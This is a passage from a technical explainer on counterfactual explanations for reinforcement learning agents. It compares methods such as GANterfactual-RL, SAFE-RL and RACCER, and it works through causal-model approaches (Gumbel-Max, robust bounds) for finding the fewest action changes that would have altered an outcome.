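| Highway | 89.6%, 92.4% | 75.7%, 70.7% | 99.6%, 53.0% |
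| Roundabout | training failed | 61.0%, 100% | 86.6%, 47.1% |
| Pong | 86.2%, 93.4% | 73.1%, 73.1% | 98.0%, 57.7% |
| Space Invaders | 90.2%, 63.2% | 33.1%, 21.9% | 50.4%, 17.0% |
| Ms Pac-Man | 91.9%, 91.5% | 34.2%, 73.0% | 41.3%, 56.3% |

Olson and colleagues' method does far better in Samadi and colleagues' test than in Huber and colleagues'. The two tests used different agents, and Samadi and colleagues searched for the settings that suited the method best. They also noticed that the method kept producing the same scenes in Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man. A generator can get a perfect success rate for "left" without explaining anything if it always returns the same screen on which the agent moves left. A high success rate is therefore only informative if the edited screen also stays close to the original.

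SAFE-RL outperforms GANterfactual-RL on both measures in every row. In a separate test on the highway task, the saliency penalty alone cut the share of changed pixels from 78% to 55% but raised the success rate only from 77% to 81%. Most of the gain in success came from another part of the training, which requires the generator to predict the saliency map of the new scene.

These edits are still far from minimal, since even SAFE-RL changes about half the pixels in four of the five tasks. Many of the changes are probably too faint to notice, so it makes more sense to look at the objects that appear or move. In one highway scene, the agent chose to accelerate. SAFE-RL surrounded the agent's car with other vehicles to make it slow down, and blocked the lane ahead and the lane on the right to make it move left. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the policy is rational.

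In the same scene, SAFE-RL was asked to make the agent keep its lane and speed, and it added a vehicle that blocked the right-hand lane. But the researchers report that the agent was already as likely to keep its lane and speed as to accelerate, so a tiny change should have been enough. The generator may have added the vehicle because of what it learned about typical traffic, rather than because it was needed to change the agent's action. The saliency map could also mislead, because it is based on the original scene and may give little weight to an empty lane where a new vehicle would matter most.

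Samadi and colleagues did not test SAFE-RL on people. They argue that its explanations would probably help, given the earlier user studies and the smaller edits.

### Showing what the agent expected

A counterfactual state can also show people how to change the environment so that an agent they can't retrain acts differently. The owner of a household robot, for example, can move a chair. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) design their explanations for this purpose in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*.

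Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues train a second model on the same records in reverse, to predict the earlier state from the action and the state that followed. If the user wanted a different action, the world model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model generates a state that could have come before it. The method does nothing to keep the generated state close to the real one.

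Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from a made-up recipe because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to pick the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw pictures of what the robot had expected at each snapshot. These extra pictures significantly improved their understanding of the robot.

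The experiment suited the method because the researchers had deliberately trained the agent in a kitchen that never changed. Its expectations therefore showed every object in its usual place, and people could find the cause by comparing two pictures. An agent trained in many kitchens might not have such definite expectations.

### How widely researchers have tried this

Few methods of this kind exist. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers 238 works that explain agents, and lists only five that produce counterfactual states, compared with 32 that produce saliency maps. Three of the five (Olson et al., Huber et al. and Samadi et al.) train a generator against a second network. None of them uses the diffusion models that now produce many counterfactuals for image classifiers. Of the other two, one makes changes from a predefined list and one looks for a sequence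 of actions that leads to the new state.

Saulières does not describe any of the five as a search over patches. The survey stops at papers from 2024, so someone may have tried one since. A remark in Olson and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests that someone has tried patch replacement on a game-playing network, but it gives no results that others could check. It is therefore unclear how many patches it would take to change an agent's action, and whether people would learn anything from them.

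The settings have been simple too. In August 2026, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic wrote in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that researchers had applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments, such as small grids and Atari games. SAFE-RL's driving tasks are a partial exception, although their vehicles are coloured boxes.

Gajcin and colleagues adapted GANterfactual-RL to a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The state consists of 38 numbers, such as the bikes at each station and the weather, and the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. The method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states they tried. This was easy to achieve because any different action counted, so moving six bikes instead of five would have been enough.

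The counterfactuals differed from the original state in 69% of the features on average, and 18% of the counterfactuals were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. People can often spot an impossible game screen, but an impossible combination of 38 numbers is much easier to miss. Three other methods in the same test considered only states that the agent could reach by acting, and none of their counterfactuals broke these limits.

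## Why is a small change to one observation not enough to explain behaviour over many steps?

A counterfactual state treats one moment of an agent's run like an image to classify. Gajcin and Dusparic show what this leaves out using a small grid where an agent must pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer might be that it had picked up the blue key earlier, that the blue lock is to the right, or that it prefers speed to safety and the fastest route crosses ice. These answers depend on the agent's past, future and preferences, but an edited frame shows only the present.

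If an agent has no memory, its action depends only on its current input, so a different input is enough to change the action. This is why a counterfactual state can explain a single action. But an edit showing that the agent would have turned left with a red key doesn't explain how it came to hold the blue one, or what turning right was for.

### Editing one frame to change the rest of the run

The most literal way to extend Goyal and colleagues' patch search would be to edit what the agent sees at one step and require the rest of the run to turn out differently. This problem, including its costs, is a thought experiment based on the formula for images, and Gajcin and Dusparic do not pose it.

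Let s_t be the frame at step t and s′ a distractor frame. The letter a now stands for actions, so let m be the vector that marks the replaced cells. At step t the agent acts on the edited map

(1 − m) ∘ f(s_t) + m ∘ P f(s′)

and at every later step it acts on what it actually sees. If τ* is the resulting trajectory and Y is the result the user asks about, such as whether a car crashed, the problem is:

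minimise ‖m‖₁ over t, m and P, subject to Y(τ*) = y′

One 7 × 7 map has 2,401 possible single edits, so twenty frames, each with its own distractor, have 20 × 2,401 = 48,020. Running g on an edited map gives only the next action, so testing an edit means simulating the rest of the run and putting every new frame through the whole network. An edit to the first frame leads to 19 new frames, and this number falls by one for each later frame, reaching zero at the last. Testing every edit therefore requires 190 × 2,401 = 456,190 new frames. With a network the size of VGG-16, processing them takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 1,200 times as many as running g once on each edited map, not counting the simulation itself.

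A simulator also can't continue from an edited feature map. It needs the positions of the cars and pedestrians, which 49 vectors of 512 numbers don't specify. The edited map may not match any possible scene.

One way around this is to treat the edit as a mistake in the agent's perception and continue the simulation from the real scene with the action the edited map produced. If the agent has no memory and chance events stay the same, edits at the same step that produce the same action lead to the same continuation. With five possible actions and 20 steps, there are at most 4 × 20 = 80 new runs to simulate instead of 48,020. But if an edit matters only through the action it causes, editing the list of actions directly is simpler.

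The other way is to suppose the scene itself was different, for example that no pedestrian was crossing. The simulator then needs a complete alternative state, and someone has to decide which alternatives count as close to the original.

### Similar states can be far apart

Gajcin and Dusparic use a chess example to show that similarity is a poor guide to which positions can be reached. They used FACE, an existing counterfactual method, to find a position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. FACE links similar examples in a dataset and looks for a short path through well-populated regions, so it already tries to avoid unrealistic answers. It returned a position that looks much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. A simpler case is a position that differs only in having one pawn a square further back, which can't be reached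 because pawns never move backwards.

They therefore propose measuring reachability, which is whether one state can be reached from another under the environment's rules, and in how many steps. An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two edits. An agent on a grid has to fetch a key and take it to a door. Its state has three features: its column, its row and whether it holds the key. It starts at column 5, row 2, without the key, and moves left. The key is six steps away, at column 1, row 4, and the door is straight up from the starting cell. A user asks why the agent didn't move up.

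| Edit that makes the agent move up | Features changed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Give it the key where it stands | 1 | 12 (six to the key and six back) |
| Move it to column 4, row 3, where a wall blocks the way left | 2 | 2 |

The key is the smaller edit if we count features, but the move is smaller if we count steps. In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) argues for counting steps. In one example, a farmer asks why an AI system predicts a poor tomato harvest. "If you had planted beans" changes one feature but goes back to the start of the season, while "if you had watered more yesterday" changes something recent. Gajcin cites psychological research showing that people tend to explain an outcome by imagining changes to the most recent events.

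The grid example gives a reason for doubt. A user who reads "it would have gone up if it had the key" learns what the agent is trying to do, but "it would have gone up beside that wall" shows little more than that agents walk around walls. The 12-step edit is probably the better explanation. A short path matters most when the user wants to bring about the other state. If the user only wants to understand the policy, its response to a distant state is also informative, provided the state is familiar enough for that response to be reliable.

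### Chance

An image classifier always gives the same output for the same feature map, but an agent can repeat an action and get a different result. The number of steps can therefore understate how hard a state is to reach. In the thesis, Gajcin imagines a rejected loan applicant who needs more disposable income and could get it in a single action by buying a lottery ticket, though almost certainly not on the first attempt. An action with a 1% chance of working takes 100 attempts on average, so a state three reliable actions away is much easier to reach than one that depends on such an action.

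Chance can also make a true statement misleading. Suppose a medical system chose the wrong treatment, and the alternative leads to moderate recovery in 99% of cases and full recovery in 1%. An explanation that shows the patient recovering fully with the alternative describes a possible outcome, but exaggerates how well that treatment usually works.

In the patch problem above, the condition Y(τ*) = y′ would have to become a probability threshold, such as reaching y′ in at least nine out of ten runs. Running each edit ten times would increase the number of simulations from 48,020 to 480,200.

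### No training set to define what is realistic

Researchers who explain classifiers usually treat an image as realistic if it resembles the training data. An agent has no fixed training set because it produces its own data as it learns. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin described the lack of a natural search space as one of the main challenges.

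The obvious substitute is a record of the states a trained agent visits, which Huber and colleagues' GANterfactual-RL learns from, but this record reflects the behaviour of only one policy. A careful driver produces few examples of near-collisions, and an agent that pursues goal A in some situation produces no examples of pursuing goal B there.

Agents are easier to explain than loan decisions in one respect. A method that edits loan applications needs rules for which changes can go together, but any state that an agent reaches by acting already obeys the rules of its environment. The environment also determines which features can change. For example, the state may include the position of the goal, but advice to move the goal is useless if no action can move it.

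### Goals, plans and policies

Gajcin and Dusparic list five things that can influence an agent's action: what it perceives, its current goal, its preferences among objectives, outside events and social expectations. For example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi may wonder why it is taking a long route. The taxi may be on its way to pick up someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger.

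If the taxi's input includes its current destination, an edited observation can change the goal like any other feature. But suppose a car fails to brake and hits the vehicle in front, and the explanation is that it would have braked if it had preferred safety to speed. If training has built the preference for speed into the network's weights, no edit to the input will change it, and the explanation describes a different policy.

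People may also want an explanation of something larger than one action. A passenger is more likely to ask why a car chose one road over another than why it turned its wheel by two degrees. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish three things to explain (an action, a plan and a whole policy), and combining these with the five causes gives 15 kinds of counterfactual. The counterfactual states generated for Atari games are all of one kind, in which different features lead to a different action.

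### Searching through actions

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, introduced a method that deals with reachability, chance and the lack of a training set, while still explaining one action in terms of features. RACCER looks for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the requested action a′. It scores each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

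- R is the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pᵢ indicates how strongly the agent favours the i-th action.
- S = 1 − P(the agent chooses a′ after A), which is the chance that the sequence fails to deliver the requested action.

The total is L = αR + βF + γS, and the experiments gave the three parts equal weight.

The second measure, fidelity, is meant to keep explanations true to the agent's habits. Gajcin's thesis gives the example of a farming system that never uses pesticides. Spraying might raise the harvest, but an explanation that relies on it would misrepresent the system. To get each pᵢ, RACCER applies a softmax to the agent's Q-values, which estimate the return from each action. For two actions with Q-values of 5 and 4, the softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27.

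In the key example, suppose the agent favours the two actions that lead to the wall with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. Then F = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the maximum is 20 actions, R = 2/20 = 0.1, and with no randomness L = 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.7. Getting the key and returning to the starting cell has R = 0.6. Its F is very close to 1, because an agent with the key would head for the door instead of going back, so L is about 1.6. RACCER would therefore choose the wall, even though the key explains more.

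The product also penalises long sequences. Even if the agent favoured all 12 actions with a strength of 0.8, F would be 0.93, so length counts against a sequence twice. Gajcin's thesis removes this effect by replacing the product with an average.

There are far too many action sequences to try them all, so RACCER builds a search tree.

1. Begin with a tree that contains only the state to be explained.
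2. Walk down the tree to a state whose actions the search has not yet tried. At each branch, choose the action with the highest value of Q + C√(ln N / Nₐ), where Q is how well the states beyond it have scored, N is the number of visits to the branching point and Nₐ is the number of times the search has taken that action there. The second term favours neglected branches, and the constant C sets its weight.
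3. Try every available action from that state and add the resulting states to the tree. If an action has random effects, add a sample of the possible results.
4. Score each new state with L. To estimate S, replay the sequence ten times and count how often the agent then chooses a′.
5. Pass the scores back up the tree, and return to step 2.
6. After 300 rounds, discard every state in which the agent would not choose a′, and return the remaining state with the lowest L.

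The search needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and not every environment has one. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function for their bike-sharing test.

RACCER searches only forwards, among states that the agent could still reach. Psychologists call statements about what could still happen prefactual ("if you raise your income, you will get the loan") and statements about what could have happened counterfactual ("if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan"), and have found that people process the two differently. RACCER's fidelity measure also favours states that the agent is likely to reach anyway, so when a user asks why the agent isn't shooting, RACCER may just show the agent lined up with its target a few moves later.

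### How RACCER compared with a generator

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small environments. In the first, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column. Trees and walls can block the shot, and the trees can grow back after the agent chops them down. The second, Frozen Lake, is a grid where a move from an icy square sometimes fails.

| | Dragon grid: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon grid: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
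|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Answers in which the agent takes the requested action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Answers that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |
| R (length) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| F (fidelity) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| S (chance of failure) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

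RACCER scores perfectly in the second row because its final filter removes every state that fails the test. The share of all requests that got a working answer is a fairer comparison, and RACCER still leads on that measure, by 75% to 58% on the dragon grid and 81% to 46% on Frozen Lake.

The last three rows favour RACCER because it minimises those quantities. To score GANterfactual-RL on them, the researchers searched for a sequence of actions to each generated state and gave the worst score, 1, when they found none. Averages of 0.98 and above mean that they hardly ever found one. Gajcin repeated the comparison for the thesis with a different search, which found a route in fewer than 5% of cases. Both searches may have missed some longer routes, but these results strongly suggest that generated states can rarely be reached in a few steps.

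The row for changed features is more surprising, because RACCER does not minimise that number. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that GANterfactual-RL did badly because its design suits images. The small grid may also matter, since one action changes only a feature or two and a state two or three actions away can't look very different. In an environment where each step changes many features, the state that takes the fewest steps to reach could more often differ from the one with the fewest changed features.

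Most of the requests that RACCER left unanswered were for actions that the agent would never take. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for instance, a well-trained agent has no reason to move left. Of the 123 unanswered requests on the dragon grid, 80 were of this kind, as were 72 of the 77 on Frozen Lake. Telling the user that the agent never takes the action in that situation would be useful, but an empty result could also mean that RACCER failed to find an answer that exists.

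The 2023 paper also argued that GANterfactual-RL is unsuitable for partly trained agents, because their partly random choices make it hard to learn which states go with which action. On Frozen Lake, the share of its counterfactuals that worked fell from 46% to 20% when the agent had a tenth of the full training. The thesis withdraws the general claim because, on the dragon grid, GANterfactual-RL did slightly better with the partly trained agent than with the fully trained one.

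The tree search's greatest weakness is that it is slow. In the thesis, it took 27 seconds per explanation on Frozen Lake and 44 on the dragon grid. In simulations of a farm and of motorway driving, a single explanation could take an hour, so Gajcin left the tree search out of those tests. On the bike-sharing task, the tree search took 191 seconds and a version that uses an evolutionary algorithm took 35. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, after more than half a day of training. The tree search changed 31% of the features on the bike-sharing task, less than half as many as GANterfactual-RL.

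### Did people understand the agent better?

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people for a study on the dragon grid and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants studied ten states for each of two agents. For each state, they saw what the agent did, one state in which it would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. They then predicted each agent's action in ten new states without explanations. Participants who had seen RACCER's explanations got 76.2% right, and those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's got 70.9%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one more correct answer in 20.

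We can't tell whether reachability produced this gain. In the researchers' measurements, 42% of GANterfactual-RL's states on this grid did not lead to the requested action. If participants saw such states at a similar rate, they were learning from false examples, and any method with correct examples might have beaten GANterfactual-RL. To isolate the effect of reachability, a study would have to compare near and distant states that all produce the requested action. The study also had no group without counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

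The two agents also had different priorities. One took longer routes to keep costs down, and the other chopped through walls to finish sooner. When asked which agent to use for a low cost and which for a fast result, people chose correctly 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the two methods was not significant. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. Gajcin suggests in the thesis that explanations of single decisions are better for predicting an action than for understanding an agent's overall preferences.

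### Three things to edit

RACCER uses actions to measure how far away a state is, but it still looks for a change in a single choice. Explaining a whole run requires editing something other than the observation, and what is edited determines which question the explanation answers.

Gajcin makes this point with a self-driving car that crashes. "The crash would not have happened at a lower speed" is useful advice and true of the road, but it doesn't explain why the car was going so fast. The car may have wrongly estimated the distance to the car in front, or predicted that the other car would speed up. Changing the car's actions can show which of them caused the crash, but showing why it took those actions requires changing its observations or its policy.

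The table lists the three possible edits. The edit in the first row has to change a single action, because requiring a one-frame edit to change the whole run brings back the problems described earlier.

| What the edit changes | What stays fixed | What must flip | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | The policy | The action at that step | Which parts of the input the agent's choice depends on |
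| The list of actions | The starting state, the rules of the environment and the chance events | The result of the run, such as a crash or a low return | Which choices led to the result, but not why the agent made them |
| The policy | The environment and the starting states | Behaviour across many situations, such as the usual choice of route | Which part of the agent's decision rule, including any preferences built into it, produces the behaviour |

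## How can one find the fewest actions that would have changed the outcome?

Suppose a patient doesn't improve after many weeks of treatment, and we want to know which few decisions, made differently, would have led to a better result. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) framed this as a search problem in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They take one recorded trajectory and look for the changes to at most k actions that would give the highest return. The result explains the outcome, but not why the doctor chose the original actions.

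In an invented example with three steps, the state is a number and the reward at each step equals the current state. The action "stay" leaves the state as it is, and "up" adds one. An agent that starts at 0 and stays three times has a return of 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. If one action can change, going up at the first step is best, with a return of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Going up at the second step gives only 1, and going up at the third gives 0 because the run ends before the higher state earns a reward. Changing the first two actions gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and changing the third as well adds nothing. The best return with k changes is therefore 0, 2 and 3 for k = 0, 1 and 2, so reaching a return of 3 takes at least two changes.

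### Why transition probabilities are not enough

In this example, each action always has the same result. When chance is involved, an MDP doesn't contain enough information to determine what would have happened. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient takes the first and isn't cured. The second would also have failed if both treatments work on the same half of patients, but it would have worked if they work on opposite halves. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and no trial can distinguish them, because nobody can give one patient both treatments from the same starting point.

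A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It replaces the transition probabilities with an equation,

S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)

where S_t is the state, A_t the action and U_t a noise term that stands for everything left to chance at step t. Once the noise is known, g gives exactly one next state. Answering a counterfactual question then takes three steps:

1. Work out which values of the noise are consistent with what happened.
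2. Replace the action.
3. Run the equation again with the new action and the same noise.

The result is a counterfactual transition probability, P_τ,t(s′ | s, a), which is the chance that action a in state s would have led to s′ at step t, given what happened at that step in the recorded trajectory τ. The state s may differ from the recorded state, because the alternative run may have reached a different state by then.

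### The Gumbel-Max model

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a form of g from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Every possible next state s gets its own noise value U_{t,s}, and the process moves to the state with the highest total:

S_{t+1} = argmax over s of { log P(s | S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s} }

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution. One draws a value by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this noise, the model selects each state with exactly its probability in the MDP, so it fits any data that the MDP fits.

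Suppose the recorded action led to state X with probability 0.8 and to state Y with probability 0.2, and X happened. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, so the noise for Y can't have been more than 1.39 above the noise for X. Under a different action, X would have had a probability of 0.9 and Y of 0.1. For Y to happen then, its noise would have had to be at least 2.20 above the noise for X, which the observed outcome rules out. The counterfactual probability of Y is therefore zero, although its probability in the MDP is 0.1.

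Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. If X happened, Y could have happened instead only if the new action multiplies the probability of Y by more than it multiplies the probability of X. Here the factors are 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for Y and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for X. If the new action had given X a probability of 0.6 and Y 0.4, Y would have been possible, with a counterfactual probability of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25.

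With only two possible next states, stability alone determines the answer. For the two treatments, it implies that the second would also have failed, because switching to it makes neither outcome more likely. Stability is an assumption about patients, and the trial data would fit the opposite assumption equally well.

With more states, the researchers estimate the probabilities by sampling. The simplest way is to draw the noise many times, discard the draws that contradict the recorded transition, and count how often the remaining draws lead to each state under the new action. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each step. In their synthetic tests, this took an average of 62 seconds per trajectory.

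### Counting changes as part of the state

To enforce the limit of k changes, Tsirtsis and colleagues enlarge the state to a pair (s, l), where l is the number of actions changed so far. Repeating the recorded action leaves l unchanged, and any other action increases l by one. When l reaches k, only the recorded action is allowed.

The next step is to find a rule, called a counterfactual policy, that picks an action for each pair and time step. The rule is used to build the explanation and does not describe how the original decision-maker chose. A rule works better than a fixed list of actions because the noise can seldom be determined exactly from the recorded run. For example, a change in week three might or might not have helped the patient, and the best second change could depend on whether it did. Each run of the rule produces one alternative list of actions, which is the explanation.

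Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected return from the last r steps, starting in state s with c = k − l changes left. If the whole run has T steps, the recorded action at this point is a_{T−r}. The value h(s, r, c) is the larger of two quantities:

- Keep the recorded action: R(s, a_{T−r}) + Σ P_τ,T−r(s′ | s, a_{T−r}) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- Change it: the maximum, over all other actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ P_τ,T−r(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

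R is the reward, and the sums run over all next states s′. If c = 0, only the first option exists, and h is 0 when no steps are left. The algorithm fills in a table of these values, starting from the end of the run. For the three-step example, the entries that matter are:

| Steps left | State | No changes left | One change left | Two changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
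| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With three steps and one change left, staying gives 0 + h(0, 2, 1) = 1 and going up gives 0 + h(1, 2, 0) = 2, so the algorithm goes up. The last row contains the answer for every k, so the fewest changes that reach a target return is the first k whose entry is at least that target.

The table has about nTk entries for n states, T steps and k changes. Each entry compares m actions, and each action needs a sum over n next states, so the work grows as n²mTk. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and three changes, filling the table takes 240,000 basic operations. Trying every list of actions with up to three changes would mean computing the expected return of 846,631 lists. With up to ten changes, the number of lists rises to about 7 × 10¹⁴, while the table needs only 800,000 operations.

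Tsirtsis and colleagues prove by induction that this method, unlike the greedy search over patches, always finds the best answer for the causal model it is given. The method works because earlier actions affect later rewards only through the current state and the number of changes left. In the patch problem, the decision layers can combine any cell with any other, so a similar table would have to record exactly which patches the search had replaced. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a greedy rule that looks one step ahead and a rule that picks actions at random. Both did worse than the full method for every k, and the random rule's results got worse as k increased.

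### Hindsight in random environments

In the synthetic tests, each run lasted 20 steps in an environment with 20 states and 10 actions, and the reward again equalled the state. Every action had one most likely next state, and the parameter α controlled how much probability the other states received. The agent took the best action 95% of the time, so it averaged one suboptimal action per run.

The alternative actions raised the expected return in every run, and raised it further as k increased. This was almost guaranteed, since the method can always repeat the recorded actions and do no worse. As uncertainty (α) rose, returns fell, but the relative improvement grew, and so did the number of different explanations for a single run. With high uncertainty and a large k, someone might have to read dozens of alternative lists of actions, so the researchers recommend a small k.

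A different action can improve the outcome even when the agent made no mistake. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chances, and another always leads to 4. The first is the better choice, with an average of 5. But if it leads to 0, the explanation will replace it with the second, because the method uses information about the random outcome that the agent didn't have when it chose.

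### The therapy sessions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used data from a clinical trial of treatments for mild to moderate depression. Of the 77 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy, they left out four who attended fewer than ten sessions. The other 73 attended up to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five severity levels, based on a questionnaire that patients filled in at each session. The action was the session's theme, from a list of 11, and the reward ran from 1 for the most severe level to 5 for no depression.

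With up to three changes of theme, the expected return rose by more than 3% for only 20% of patients, or about 15 people. A patient who stays at the middle level for 20 sessions has a return of 60, so a 3% gain is worth slightly less than two sessions spent one level lower. Allowing more changes made little difference. The researchers conclude that most therapists' choices were close to optimal in retrospect. But the gains would also be small if the choice of theme hardly affects severity, or if the data were too sparse to show an effect.

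For one patient, changing the 11th, 14th and 17th sessions raised the expected return by 9.5%. The 11th session came when the patient had begun to get worse after an earlier improvement. The explanations consistently replaced sessions on cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine their habits of thought, with sessions on behavioural activation, which focuses on pleasant activities and daily routine. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe.

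The psychologist's opinion supports the advice in general, but can't confirm that this patient would have recovered. The method treats the transition probabilities as exact, although they came from at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme. Therapists also chose the themes for reasons that a severity level doesn't capture. For example, relapse prevention probably comes late in a course of therapy, when many patients are already better, so it may look more effective than it is. The researchers warn that their results don't suggest malpractice, and they did not test whether the explanations help therapists.

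### Other causal models fit the same data

Even if the transition probabilities were known exactly, they would not determine the causal model. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four possible next states. The recorded action gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative action gives 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One simple causal model lays the states end to end along a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and the next state is the one that contains a randomly drawn point. Suppose the recorded action led to state 2, so the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. If the states are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would have led to state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4. Each ordering gives its answer with certainty, and no data can show which is right.

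Stability rules out the first answer, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before, but it still allows some strange results. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a treatment that changes the probabilities of a bad, better or best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose an untreated patient had the middle outcome. If doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone, this patient's outcome with treatment couldn't have been bad. Stability still allows a bad outcome, because its probability stays the same while that of the middle outcome falls. Under the Gumbel-Max model, the probability that treatment would have made this patient worse is about 6%.

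Oberst and Sontag left open whether any other model satisfies stability in general. Haugh and Singal showed that others do, so choosing Gumbel-Max requires an assumption beyond stability. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) proposes choosing a model from a wider family by a numerical criterion, such as how little the estimated effect of a treatment varies. This makes estimates more precise, but they are still wrong if the chosen model is wrong.

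Haugh and Singal instead calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model could give. In their example, a woman died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and a court wants to know how likely she would have been to survive with them. Experts who are confident that a better treatment never leads to a worse outcome can add this as a constraint. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reports that such constraints often make the range much narrower.

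### Bounds for a whole run

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas for these ranges in an MDP. Let p be the probability of the transition that happened, and q the probability that the alternative action leads to s′. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of s′ lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

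The recorded transition happens for a share p of all possible noise values, and the bounds depend on how much those values can overlap with the share q that lead to s′. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the range is 0.5 to 0.75. For the two treatments, p and q are both 0.5 and the range is 0 to 1, so we can't tell anything from the data about whether the second would have worked. The range is also 0 to 1 with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6. The bounds therefore tend to be least informative about surprising events, which are often the ones people want explained.

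To narrow the ranges, Lally and colleagues assume stability and a second condition, which they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that happened can't be less likely under the alternative action than it ordinarily would be, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't be more likely. Gumbel-Max breaks the second requirement in one small example, where it raises the probability of a possible outcome that didn't occur from 0.6 to 0.65. The range in that example is 0 to 1 without assumptions, and the two conditions narrow it to exactly 0.6, but they usually have much less effect. Across five test environments, they reduced the average width of the ranges by between 1% and 18%.

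The researchers then choose actions that maximise the expected return under the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. The next table compares this robust method with one that assumes Gumbel-Max. Neither method limits the number of changes here. Both columns of returns show worst cases, averaged over 100 recorded runs.

| Environment | Average width of range | Robust method | Gumbel-Max |
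|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, unpredictable | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust method was bound to score highest because it maximises the quantity in the table. The size of the gaps matters more, and for sepsis the gap is the difference between a clearly positive expected return and a slightly negative one. When the methods are compared on average rather than worst-case performance, Gumbel-Max sometimes does better, as it did for one simulated sepsis patient whose recorded treatment had ended very badly. The formulas also avoid sampling, which made building the counterfactual model between 4 and 251 times faster.

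### The fewest changes that work under every model

In October 2026, the same researchers, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, brought back the limit on changes in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They look for the smallest number of changes that guarantees an expected return of at least λ. The guarantee must hold for every causal model that satisfies their two conditions, and for every set of transition probabilities within a margin of error around the estimates. Like Tsirtsis and colleagues' recursion, theirs counts the remaining changes, but it assumes the worst probabilities within the bounds at each step. They raise the limit one change at a time until the guaranteed return reaches λ.

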